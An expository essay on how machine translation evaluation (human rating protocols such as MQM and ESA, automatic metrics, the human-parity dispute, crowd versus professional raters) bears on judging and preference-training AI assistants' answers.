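# What machine translation evaluation teaches about judging AI assistants' answers

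## How translations and assistant answers are judged

Machine translation evaluation measures how good a computer program's translations are. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, because developers need to know whether a change helped and users need to know which system to trust. Much of the work now happens at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where many systems translate the same texts and the organisers have people score the results.

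AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pose a similar problem. They also write free text, two good answers to the same question may hardly share a sentence, and someone still has to decide which assistant is better. Translation researchers faced this problem earlier and have already made many of the mistakes. How useful their experience is for assistants depends on how similar judging answers is to judging translations.

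### Why a translation is hard to score

The German sentence *Das Konzert fällt morgen aus* can be correctly translated as "The concert tomorrow is cancelled" or "There will be no concert tomorrow". "The concert is tomorrow" is fluent English but means the opposite. A system could produce it by missing the last word, *aus*. *Fällt* alone means "falls", but together with *aus* it means that something will not take place.

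Someone who reads German sees the error at once, but someone who reads only the English sees nothing wrong and might even like that version best because it is the shortest. A program that compares wording can do even worse by scoring the wrong translation above a correct one. Suppose it checks each candidate against a reference, a translation that somebody approved in advance, which reads "The concert tomorrow is cancelled". All four words of the wrong translation occur in the reference, but only two of the six words in "There will be no concert tomorrow" do.

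The obvious remedy, checking against a list of every correct translation, is unavailable in practice because nobody has the list. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes the set of correct answers as "large and usually unknown". *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) presented an annotation tool that stores huge numbers of correct translations compactly, and found that ordinary sentences have billions of them. For *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013), translators used a similar device to specify millions per sentence. The paper described reliance on a few references, typically just one, as a key obstacle to automatic evaluation.

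Translation quality also depends on more than correctness. Freitag and colleagues ask what a rater should do when one translation sounds more natural and the other is slightly more accurate. There is no neutral answer, because the choice depends on whether the text is a novel or a drug label. In *What is a Better Translation?*, Koehn (2011) looked back on six years of running evaluation campaigns. He attributed the difficulty to translation being about meaning, when nobody has a settled account of when two texts mean the same thing.

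### How people rate translations

ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on language processing by computer, made the first large attempt at a standard procedure for judging translations. John B. Carroll's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), written for the committee, divides quality into intelligibility, which is how clearly the translation reads on its own, and fidelity, which is how well it keeps the sense of the original. A translation can be high in one and low in the other.

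Carroll took sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three made by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian rated them on nine-point scales. They rated intelligibility without reference to the original. To rate fidelity, they took what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original (or, for the undergraduates, a careful English version of it) and rated how much new information it added. The more it added, the worse the translation. Carroll reserved the top score of 9 for cases where the original completely changed or reversed the meaning taken from the translation, so the concert sentence would score a 9.

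Raters who didn't know Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. Fidelity ratings closely tracked intelligibility ratings and added information for only a few sentences. This is probably specific to the machine output of 1966, which was both hard to read and inaccurate, so a rater who noticed one fault had in effect noticed both. Smooth English is not evidence of accuracy when a system produces it every time.

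Later researchers kept both criteria but renamed fidelity "adequacy" and intelligibility "fluency". At the first WMT campaign, in 2006, the participating researchers rated translations on both, using five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016, WMT raters instead ranked several translations of the same sentence. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking took less effort and that raters agreed with each other more often. But ranking gives only an order, so the best of five bad translations gets the same rank as the best of five good ones.

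In 2017 WMT switched to direct assessment, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy. According to Freitag and colleagues, WMT made the change because raters were more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one, and because fluency ratings tracked adequacy ratings so closely that asking for both seemed wasteful. Carroll had found a similar correlation fifty years earlier. Since 2022 WMT has added fuller descriptions of what the points on the scale mean.

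A single score doesn't show why a rater chose it. If one rater gives "The concert is tomorrow" a 70 and another gives it a 10, we can't tell whether they disagree about the error or the first rater missed it. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which grew out of EU research projects between 2012 and 2018, has trained raters mark every error and give it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. WMT has used MQM to test automatic metrics since 2021. Because MQM is slow and needs specialists, Kocmi and colleagues devised a lighter protocol called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then score the translation from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view.

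In one of their examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data, and the rater gave the translation 70. In another, a system turned a list of leaf vegetables into cabbages, kale and lard, and the translation got 17.

ESA is now the usual protocol. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used it with professional annotators for all but two of the language pairs that people rated, and used MQM for those two. For 2026, WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which raters see several translations of a document side by side and score each one. The field has partly returned to comparing translations after nine years of rating them one at a time, but this time raters also give absolute scores.

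### How programs score translations

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and a developer may want to test a system twenty times in a week. BLEU, which a team at IBM published in 2002, was the first automatic metric to be widely used. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the proportion in a system's output that also occur in one or more reference translations. A repeated sequence counts no more times than it appears in a single reference. BLEU combines the four proportions over a whole test set and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the references.

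BLEU does not measure meaning, as the concert sentence shows. It was appealing because, over hundreds of sentences, a better system tends to share more wording with a professional translator, and unlucky cases partly cancel out. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English speakers' ratings of Chinese–English translations. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it came from five sets of translations, two of them produced by humans.

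For the next family of metrics, developers train a neural network to predict the scores that people have given translations. COMET and MetricX are the best known. Some of these metrics use a reference as well as the source (the text to be translated) and the translation. Others use only the source and the translation, so no one has to write a reference.

Such a metric can make mistakes that a person would not. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, needed substitutes for missing human references at WMT, and at first used reference-free metrics to pick the best machine translation of each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the picks were in the wrong language. Of the 198 picks that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The Russian was fluent, and the metrics scored it above correct Kazakh. Presumably the ratings used to train the metrics included few cases like this,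 since a human rater would hardly need a scale to judge a translation in the wrong language.

The newest family is the model judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a new translation model, relies on one for its main results because the developers found that trained metrics no longer tracked human ratings well. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each translation without a reference, scoring adequacy and fluency separately, as undergraduates did in Carroll's 1966 scheme.

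It is less clear whether model judges are better at every task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at judging which system is better on average, but metrics that use a reference translation did better at scoring individual segments. The average is enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but someone looking for a single badly translated sentence in a contract needs segment scores.

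### How preferences train an assistant

Developers use human judgments to train assistants as well as to evaluate them. After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, partly on which answers people prefer.

Judging assistant answers begins when the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Suppose the prompt is "Is tomorrow's concert still on?" Answer A is "Yes, doors open at seven." Answer B is "I can't see the venue's announcements, so check its website before you leave." Some raters will pick A because it answers the question, and others will pick B.

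Many thousands of such choices go into a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a number, *r*. Training adjusts the network until the answers people chose tend to get the higher numbers. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A is preferred is about 73%. If they score the same, it is 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction. A reward of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas an ESA score of 85 is supposed to have one.

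The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that scores well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

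People test the finished assistant in much the same way. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues observe in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) that comparison is the dominant method outside translation, and they attribute this to the lack of protocols for absolute scores. Their example is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers and choose one. Developers also have models choose between answers, in both training and evaluation, as Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues note in *Déjà Vu* (2025).

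So the same kind of judgment can be used both to train an assistant and to evaluate it. If raters tend to mistake confident answers for correct ones, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher, the assistant will become more confident, and the next group of raters, who share the bias, will record an improvement. Adding more raters with that bias would only make the wrong result look more certain. To find the error, someone has to check the answers against something other than raters' preferences.

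Translation has a version of this loop too. One study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* adapts direct preference optimization to translation, using a trained quality metric in place of human preferences. The gains appeared in both automatic metrics and human evaluation. When human raters doubt a translation's score, they can at least go back to the source text.

### What a translation answers to, and what an answer answers to

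A correct translation says what the source text says, so a competent bilingual reader who compares the two has nearly everything needed to find errors. The translation should match the source even when the source is false. If a German sentence says that tomorrow's concert is cancelled, but the concert is going ahead, "The concert tomorrow is cancelled" is still the right translation, and a translator who corrected it would be making a mistake.

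An assistant's answer has no source text to check it against. Whether "Yes, doors open at seven" is a good answer depends on whether the concert is going ahead, which a rater can't learn from the prompt or the answer. It also depends on what the user wants. Someone about to leave the house may type the same question as someone seeking a refund, but the first needs a yes or no, while the second needs to know who cancelled the concert and when.

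Raters can judge the fluency of an assistant's answer much as they judge a translation's. Adequacy has to be split in two. In translation, the source text shows raters both what the text is for and what the translation has to get right. For an assistant's answer, raters have to judge separately whether it serves the user's aim and whether its claims are true, because an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. A source text also roughly determines how long its translation should be, which is why BLEU can penalise short output, whereas the right length for an answer may be one line or two pages, depending on the question.

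The distinction between the tasks is less clear than this suggests. Raters can check an assistant's summary against the report it summarises, and anyone can check the answer to a sum. Translation tasks have also become more like assistant tasks. Under the WMT (2026) rules for that year's general task, each text comes with instructions, such as to write formally, follow a glossary or keep a file format intact, and ignoring them counts as a translation error. Raters therefore have to judge the translation against the instructions as well as the source.

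### The case for borrowing from translation

Kreutzer and colleagues argue that people who evaluate multilingual language models are running into problems translation researchers have already met. In their view, the two fields have similar tasks and histories, since both judge free text in many languages and have had to do so while the systems kept improving.

A survey of public benchmarks for text generation found problems similar to those translation researchers had faced. Most of the test sets have fewer than 500 prompts per language, while translation sets often have over a thousand. Laboratories report results on the same benchmark with different metrics, and sometimes don't say which languages they tested. Open-ended tasks rely on model judges, but little research has tested how well those judges work in the language concerned. In translation, different programs computed BLEU differently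 for years, so published scores were not comparable until a standard tool appeared in 2018. Metrics that had worked for older translation systems stopped working when neural systems produced better translations.

Kreutzer and colleagues argue that translation research has meta-evaluation, the testing of evaluation methods themselves, and that the newer field mostly lacks it. WMT has run a shared task on meta-evaluation since 2007. Meta-evaluation requires human judgments and automatic scores of the same outputs, and for most languages human judgments of assistant answers are missing. Kreutzer and colleagues support their argument with small experiments in which a routine precaution from translation research changes or qualifies a comparison between two models. Tom Kocmi, one of Kreutzer's colleagues on the paper, also helps organise WMT's general task, so the paper comes from people who know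 translation evaluation well and have some reason to think highly of it.

They also limit the claim. Open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation and have less well-defined criteria, so some methods may transfer less well than others. They expect this gap to shrink because benchmarks are moving towards expert work such as coding and mathematics, where the criteria are tighter.

That seems right for coding and mathematics. It helps less when someone asks whether to leave a job, because that question does not become better defined as models improve. The caveat also affects some parts of the argument much more than others. The number of prompts a test needs hardly depends on having a source text, and neither does whether two laboratories ran the same program. But WMT has never had to settle what a rater should mark as an error in "Yes, doors open at seven", or how the rater would find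 out.

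## Who is qualified to rate

Suppose a German sentence says that tomorrow's concert is cancelled, and the translation reads "The concert is tomorrow." A rater can miss this error or score it wrongly for several reasons. She may not know how *aus* changes the meaning of the German verb, or she may know but read too fast because she has many more sentences to rate. Her instructions may not specify how many points to deduct for a reversed meaning. She may also see the sentence without the next one, which mentions refunds and would have revealed the mistake.

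An expert rater knows enough to notice what is wrong with a translation, which takes command of both languages and usually some experience of translating. Care, time, access to context and training in the protocol are separate from expertise, though hard to separate from it in practice. A research team that replaces crowd workers (people who take rating jobs online without professional training in the task) with professional translators may also pay more, allow more time and write better instructions. If the ranking of systems then changes, expertise may not account for the whole change.

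### The dispute over human parity

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). The team defined parity as scores that do not differ significantly from those of human translations of the same text. It hired bilingual crowd workers to rate how accurately a single English translation conveyed the meaning of a Chinese sentence, on a slider from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each.

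This was a careful evaluation by the standards of the time. The team followed WMT's procedure, repeated the ratings on several subsets of the data, released everything, and said that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. They also added deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to mark them down. This check catches raters who aren't reading, but attentive raters can pass it without knowing enough to see subtle mistakes. The definition of parity makes this worse, because a system reaches parity more easily when raters notice less.

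Two groups replied within months, using the released translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators to choose between the human and the machine translation. On single sentences, the professionals thought the machine more accurate 50% of the time and the human 41%, with the rest ties. The difference was not significant, in effect reproducing Microsoft's result. On whole articles, the figures were 37% for the machine and 52% for the human, a significant difference. In one article about an app, the human translator wrote "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine produced "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object to the name.

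Expertise did not help raters much in judging accuracy without context. But when they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred the human translation even when rating single sentences.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers in language technology. Both groups ranked the same translations, with the previous and next source sentences in view. Both put the human translation first, but the professionals did so by nearly three times the margin, and only their margin was statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130 for the researchers. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are low, and the professionals' value comes from only one pair of people. The less expert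 group were researchers, so the experiment did not test the kind of crowd worker Microsoft had used.

Toral and colleagues also found a problem with the test sentences. Half came from English news that translators had put into Chinese for WMT, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than text originally written in the same language, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. The raters put the machine slightly ahead on these sentences but the human clearly ahead on those originally written in Chinese.

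Toral and colleagues then reanalyzed Microsoft's own crowd ratings, using only the texts originally written in Chinese. The human translation came out ahead there too. The evidence is borderline, since one version of the analysis gave p = 0.06 and another met the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Still, it takes some of the blame off the crowd workers, who had apparently noticed a difference on the harder half of the test. Including the easier half had hidden that difference.

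The two groups wrote a longer follow-up together. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) recommended professional raters, whole documents, source texts in their original language and a separate rating for fluency. They also warned against heavily editing the human translations for style. They had bought a second professional translation whose vendor had polished the English, which made it less accurate. Professional raters no longer significantly preferred it to the machine translation for accuracy, so a finding of "human parity" depends partly on which human translation is used for comparison.

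These experiments used very few raters, as the papers note: five in one, four per condition in another, and one person for the detailed error analysis. The best outside support comes from WMT's 2019 campaign, which switched to original source texts and showed raters the surrounding document. In English–Czech, human translation beat the same system that had outscored it a year earlier.

### Crowd and professional rankings

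Freitag and colleagues ran the larger test, re-rating output from WMT's 2020 campaign for 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments. They compared ten "systems" for each language pair, including three human translations for English–German and two for Chinese–English. Six professional translators marked errors under MQM with access to the whole document, and three of them rated each segment.

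MQM changed the rankings a great deal. In the original WMT ratings for Chinese–English, crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of nine. The other human translation was the reference, so it wasn't scored. MQM ranked the first translation second, behind only the other human one. For English–German, linguists had produced one of the human translations by paraphrasing an existing one as heavily as they could. It rose from tenth to third, ahead of every machine.

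WMT and MQM differed in much more than their raters, so their different results don't show that crowd workers cannot judge good translations. WMT's Chinese–English raters compared each output with the reference without seeing the Chinese, which put correct translations with different wording at a disadvantage. Many segments had no usable WMT rating, while every segment had three MQM ratings. The WMT raters who put the German paraphrase last were researchers and translators, so that reversal isn't evidence about crowd workers.

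Freitag and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which crowd workers and a separate pool of six professionals scored the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, with the source and the document in view. The table gives each group's average scores and ranks for two human translations and, for each language pair, the machine system that ranked highest under MQM.

| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM rank |
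|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, human | 9 | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 2 |
| Chinese–English, best machine | 1 | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 3 |
| English–German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 3 |
| English–German, best machine | 3 | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 4 |

The crowd ranked systems better than the headline result suggests. In English–German, the crowd and the professionals ordered only three of the 45 pairs of systems differently, and both put the two ordinary human translations at the top. In Chinese–English, they ordered 17 pairs differently, probably because the translations were closer in quality. The professionals' average scores ranged from 3.89 to 4.34 there, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 in English–German. A crowd can rank systems that differ widely in quality, but it becomes less accurate as the differences shrink.

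The crowd scores are also closer together. In English–German, professionals rated the best human translation 1.21 points above the best machine translation, while the crowd rated it 0.20 above. Each segment had only one crowd rating but three professional ones, which makes the crowd averages noisier. But noise would widen the gap as often as it narrowed it, so it can't explain a sixfold reduction. The crowd workers must have judged differently. It is harder to tell whether they lacked knowledge or effort, because a worker who can't see the errors and one who isn't looking for them could both give nearly everything a 5.

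The choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the choice of protocol. Two separate pools of professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order, although one gave simple scores and the other marked errors. A team that can hire professionals but has no time for the slower error marking can therefore probably use simple scores to rank systems. The two methods agreed much less on individual segments.

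Freitag and colleagues also found that almost all the automatic metrics they tested agreed with MQM better than WMT's human ratings did. This held for ranking machine translations against each other, so it does not show that programs are better judges than crowds in general, as people sometimes conclude. When the comparison included the human translations, the metrics' average rank correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 in English–German. This happened because the metrics did not reflect the human translations' higher quality, so nobody could have used them to settle the parity dispute.

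Freitag and colleagues call the professional MQM ratings a "platinum standard" and judge every other method by its agreement with them. This is circular, and professional translators might simply like translations that resemble their own work. They also differ among themselves; in Chinese–English, the strictest of the six gave about 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient. Their verdict is still more than taste, because they had to mark the words at fault, and anyone who reads both languages can check those words.

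### Knowledge, care and time

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the raters' qualities from that of the protocol. It compared three groups of raters on English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign, one by a human and seven by machines.

WMT's own raters, using ESA, spent a median of 34 seconds on a segment and marked 0.65 errors on average. In-house evaluators, who also used ESA, took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors. They were native Russian speakers who had passed an advanced English test, but they didn't need a degree or any experience in translation. Thirteen professional translators took more than six minutes and marked 4.66 errors, using a new protocol called RATE, which has more error categories and five levels of severity.

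Most of the increase came before the professional translators or the new protocol were introduced. This suggests that good English and enough time account for more of the difference than professional experience does. The comparison is imperfect because the in-house group's instructions also included extra examples of errors, and nobody varied language skill and time separately.

More marks do not necessarily mean more errors, either. Popov and colleagues report that the professionals caught 90% of the errors WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters caught only 21% of the professionals'. The 90% overstates the agreement, because a segment where WMT's raters marked nothing counts as full agreement. Even the two careful groups often marked different errors. The professionals caught 65% of the in-house group's errors, and the in-house group caught 52% of the professionals'.

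In 2021, professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. In Popov and colleagues' study, two machine systems scored higher than the human translation for accuracy (83.7 and 82.4 out of 100, against 80.8), though the human translation still led in fluency (87.1, against 84.1 for the best machine). WMT's quicker ratings of the same segments showed no statistically significant difference among seven of the eight translations, including the human one. Insensitive ratings hid the human translator's lead in 2018, and they can now hide a machine's lead too.

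### Whether raters need the whole document

The parity dispute gave strong reasons to show raters more than one sentence, but newer studies complicate the case. In *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext*, Flückiger, Amrhein and colleagues (2025) had professional translators compare two commercial systems segment by segment, with the full text in view. In three of four language directions, the two systems won about the same number of segments. When the researchers counted which system had won more segments within each text, Supertext came out ahead in those three. They suggest this was because Supertext was more consistent. In one text, for instance, DeepL translated the German *Startseite* as "start page", "home page" and "Home page", while Supertext wrote "homepage" every time.

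The evidence is weak. Both results come from the same segment votes, and nobody judged a document as a whole. The clearest of the three wins was 10 texts to 7, with 3 ties, and 17 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more often than not. The raters also worked for Supertext, although they did not know who had produced each translation.

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) collected 18,420 ESA ratings of English–Korean translations from ten professionals. The raters saw some segments alone, some in a normal document from a single system, and some in a document stitched together from several systems' output, where names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one segment to the next. If context matters, the stitched documents should score worse.

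Raters didn't score the stitched documents lower. The average was 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for normal documents and 86.9 for stitched ones, and raters marked about 2.3 or 2.4 errors per segment in all three conditions. But when three raters saw a normal and a stitched version of the same passage and were asked which was the work of a single translator, they picked the normal one 87% of the time.

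Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating form is at fault. In ESA, raters see the whole document but score each segment separately, and an inconsistency between two segments is not an error in either one alone. This would also explain the different result in the 2018 experiment, where Läubli and colleagues asked raters for one verdict on the whole article. The machine system in that experiment also translated each sentence separately, so it probably made more errors of this kind. The Korean result covers only one language pair, and the stitching disturbed only consistency. It could not create the mistakes a single system makes when it gets the context wrong, such as using the wrong pronoun for a woman.

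For assistants, the conversation is the equivalent of the document. A rater who scores a long conversation one answer at a time may notice that the sixth answer contradicts the second but have nowhere to record it. Showing her the whole conversation will not solve this unless someone also asks her about the conversation as a whole.

### Experts and crowds on assistant answers

To properly test whether the translation findings apply to AI assistants, researchers would need experts and crowd workers to rate the same answers on the same scale. Such data are rare. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) audited thirteen datasets that researchers use to check model judges, and reports that few such datasets include separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups.

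SummEval, a 2021 collection, contains 1,600 summaries, produced by sixteen summarisation programs from the same hundred news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The SummEval paper had already noted that the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. Narayanan calculated that the correlation between the groups' averages was between 0.006 and 0.072, depending on the criterion.

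Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were responding to something they all saw rather than clicking at random. But their scores depended more on which article was being summarized than on which program wrote the summary. The program explained between 18% and 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's scores therefore gave no usable ranking of the programs, a worse result than the blurred ranking from Freitag's crowd.

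This undermines the common practice of treating agreement among raters as a sign of quality, since SummEval's crowd raters would have passed that check. A claim that a model judge agrees with human ratings also means little unless it specifies which raters, because the largest judge Narayanan tested had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd.

The experts' advantage may not come from their expertise, however. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. Narayanan does not claim to know what caused the difference, or that the experts were right. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used the same four criteria and found two model judges closer to the experts than the crowd was on everything except fluency. On fluency, both the crowd and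 the models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Judging fluency takes no special knowledge, so one would expect ordinary readers to manage it best. Perhaps the groups meant different things by the word.

Lessons from translation evaluation are easy to apply to summaries, since the summarized article serves as a source text. The evidence for ordinary assistant answers is more indirect.

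*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions, had 468 crowd workers rate 900 answers, with about five workers rating each answer. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the workers' average at 0.58. The researchers read through cases where the judge and the workers differed, and tended to side with the judge. They suggested that the workers lacked either domain knowledge or time, which is the same uncertainty as in translation. They were also grading a judge they had chosen themselves, with no panel of outside experts to settle the disagreements.

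Hiring experts does not guarantee agreement either. For *InsightPro* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them, and their scores correlated at 0.57. They agreed least on soundness, where one would most want an expert's opinion. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose between paired research reports written by AI. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The sample was only ten pairs, but the result suggests that the experts did not share much of a standard.

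Professional translators also disagree a good deal (kappa of 0.254), but they can check the source text, and averaging their ratings over a thousand or more segments still gives a stable ranking. Two scientists who disagree about whether an untested idea is promising may have to wait for someone to run the experiment.

None of this evidence shows a ranking of chat assistants changing when specialists replace ordinary users, as the Chinese–English ranking of translation systems did. Such reversals probably exist, because the conditions that produced them in translation, fluent output with subtle errors and raters in a hurry, are at least as common when people rate a chatbot's advice on tax or medication. But the size of the effect for assistants is unknown, and the English–German result shows that a crowd can get most of a ranking right when the differences are large enough.

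### When the user is the expert

Suppose someone asks an assistant to suggest a name for her café. A branding consultant may know which names are hard to spell or already taken, but if the owner prefers another suggestion, the consultant's opinion doesn't make her wrong. She is the authority on what she likes, and on much else that the answer depends on, such as who her customers are and whether she likes puns.

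Group tastes fall between private taste and professional knowledge. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes a method for fitting a model's replies to the norms of a particular online community. To check the results, the researchers recruited three experts for each community and had them compare the model's reply with one that a real member had written in the same situation. These experts had to know how community members talk to each other, and a linguistics degree could not replace that knowledge. Model judges matched the experts' majority choice about 78% of the time, so even this kind of judgment is somewhat predictable.

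When an assistant answers a single user, only that user is qualified to judge the answer, so a researcher can't measure agreement between qualified raters. If two café owners prefer different names for their cafés, neither is wrong, and averaging their choices might produce a name that both find merely acceptable. Translation researchers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise to reduce, but some of the disagreement between users reflects differences in what they want.

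The user's ability to judge an answer is also limited. Someone who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her other tablets knows which tablets she takes, but not how they interact. A pharmacist would know, but can't judge the answer without a list of the tablets. One workable option is for the user to write down her situation and what she wants, and for the pharmacist to rate the answer against that description, which partly serves the purpose a source text serves for a translator. The description will be incomplete in a way that source texts usually aren't, because she may leave out details she doesn't know are relevant, such as kidney trouble.

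## Marking errors instead of giving one score

Even a qualified rater can give a translation 70 out of 100 for reasons nobody else can check. Under MQM, she has to record those reasons as specific errors, marking where each one occurs, what type it is and how severe it is.

### From marks to a score

Researchers usually use the version that Freitag and colleagues set out in 2021. The rater works through a document in order, with the source beside the translation, and highlights each fault as narrowly as she can. Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors, but if a single stretch of text has several faults, she records only the worst. For an omission, she highlights the source words that the translator dropped. Whether something is an error can depend on context, since a phrase that looks odd alone may be right for the document.

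She then picks a category. The main ones are accuracy (the translation adds, drops or changes meaning), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats.

An error is major if it could confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or sits in a prominent place. It is minor if readers would notice it but still understand the text correctly. Raters can also leave a neutral mark for something they would merely have put differently. If a segment is too garbled for anyone to separate its errors, raters give it a single "non-translation" mark.

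The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 0 for a neutral mark. A non-translation gets 25 points, the same as five major errors. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score. The final score is the average over raters.

Suppose the sentence about the cancelled concert is followed by *Ihre Karten können Sie an der Kasse zurückgeben* ("You can return your tickets at the box office"). A system translates both sentences as "The concert is tomorrow. You can give back your tickets at the box ofice ."

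| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is tomorrow" | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Major | 5 |
| "give back" | Style (awkward) | Minor | 1 |
| "ofice" | Fluency (spelling) | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the last full stop | Fluency (punctuation) | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **7.1** |

That is a bad score. In the 2021 English–German ratings, the two ordinary human translations averaged less than one point per segment.

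Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by fixing minor errors at 1, trying weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and resampling their ratings to see how often the systems kept the same order. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable order and clear differences between systems. It was not based on any measurement of how much harm a major error does. The general MQM standard recommends 10 for major errors and adds a critical level weighted 100. Freitag and colleagues left that level out because which errors are critical depends on what the text is for.

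The exact weight for major errors made little difference to the main result. In Chinese–English, the lower-scoring of the two human translations had 2.81 points from major errors and 0.82 from minor ones, while the best machine had 4.26 and 0.79. If major errors counted for 1 point instead of 5, the human translation would still be ahead, with about 1.4 points to the machine's 1.6. But if only minor errors counted, it would come last of ten. Because punctuation errors had a tiny weight, they accounted for under 2% of the machine systems' points in English–German, even though they were a fifth of all the marks.

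### What the marks add, and what ESA leaves out

A rater who gives a single number can take off 20 points because the wording surprised her. If she has to mark errors, she must say which words are wrong, so she has nothing to mark in a translation that is free but correct. Freitag and colleagues think this is why raters who marked errors ranked the German paraphrase high, though WMT's raters had put it last. But marking errors can't be the whole explanation, because the professionals who gave only simple scores ranked it just as high.

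A publisher of drug labels can also use the marks to recalculate the scores with more weight on accuracy, without hiring anyone to mark the translations again. Developers can use them to see what to fix. In English–German, for example, machines lost about four times as many points to mistranslation as people did. In both language pairs, though, people lost more points than machines for additions, probably because they had added words to make the text read better.

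Raters need training to use the categories, and Kocmi and colleagues paid their MQM specialists double the hourly wage. ESA saves money by dropping the categories. It also has a "missing" tag for omissions, so raters don't have to mark the source. In a test on 13 English–German translations, one of them human, the average rater took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The results from each protocol agreed with WMT's own MQM ratings on the order of about 95% of the pairs of translations.

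ESA raters also choose the final score themselves, because adding up error weights has awkward effects. A text twice as long with the same density of errors gets twice the penalty. One mistake may also need two marks, as when choosing the wrong German verb for "enter" makes the auxiliary verb wrong too. When Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the ESA marks, using weights of 5 and 1, those scores agreed less well with WMT's ratings than the raters' own scores did.

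An attention check, in which the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, suggests why. ESA raters marked the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. But ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so they had often noticed the problem without marking it.

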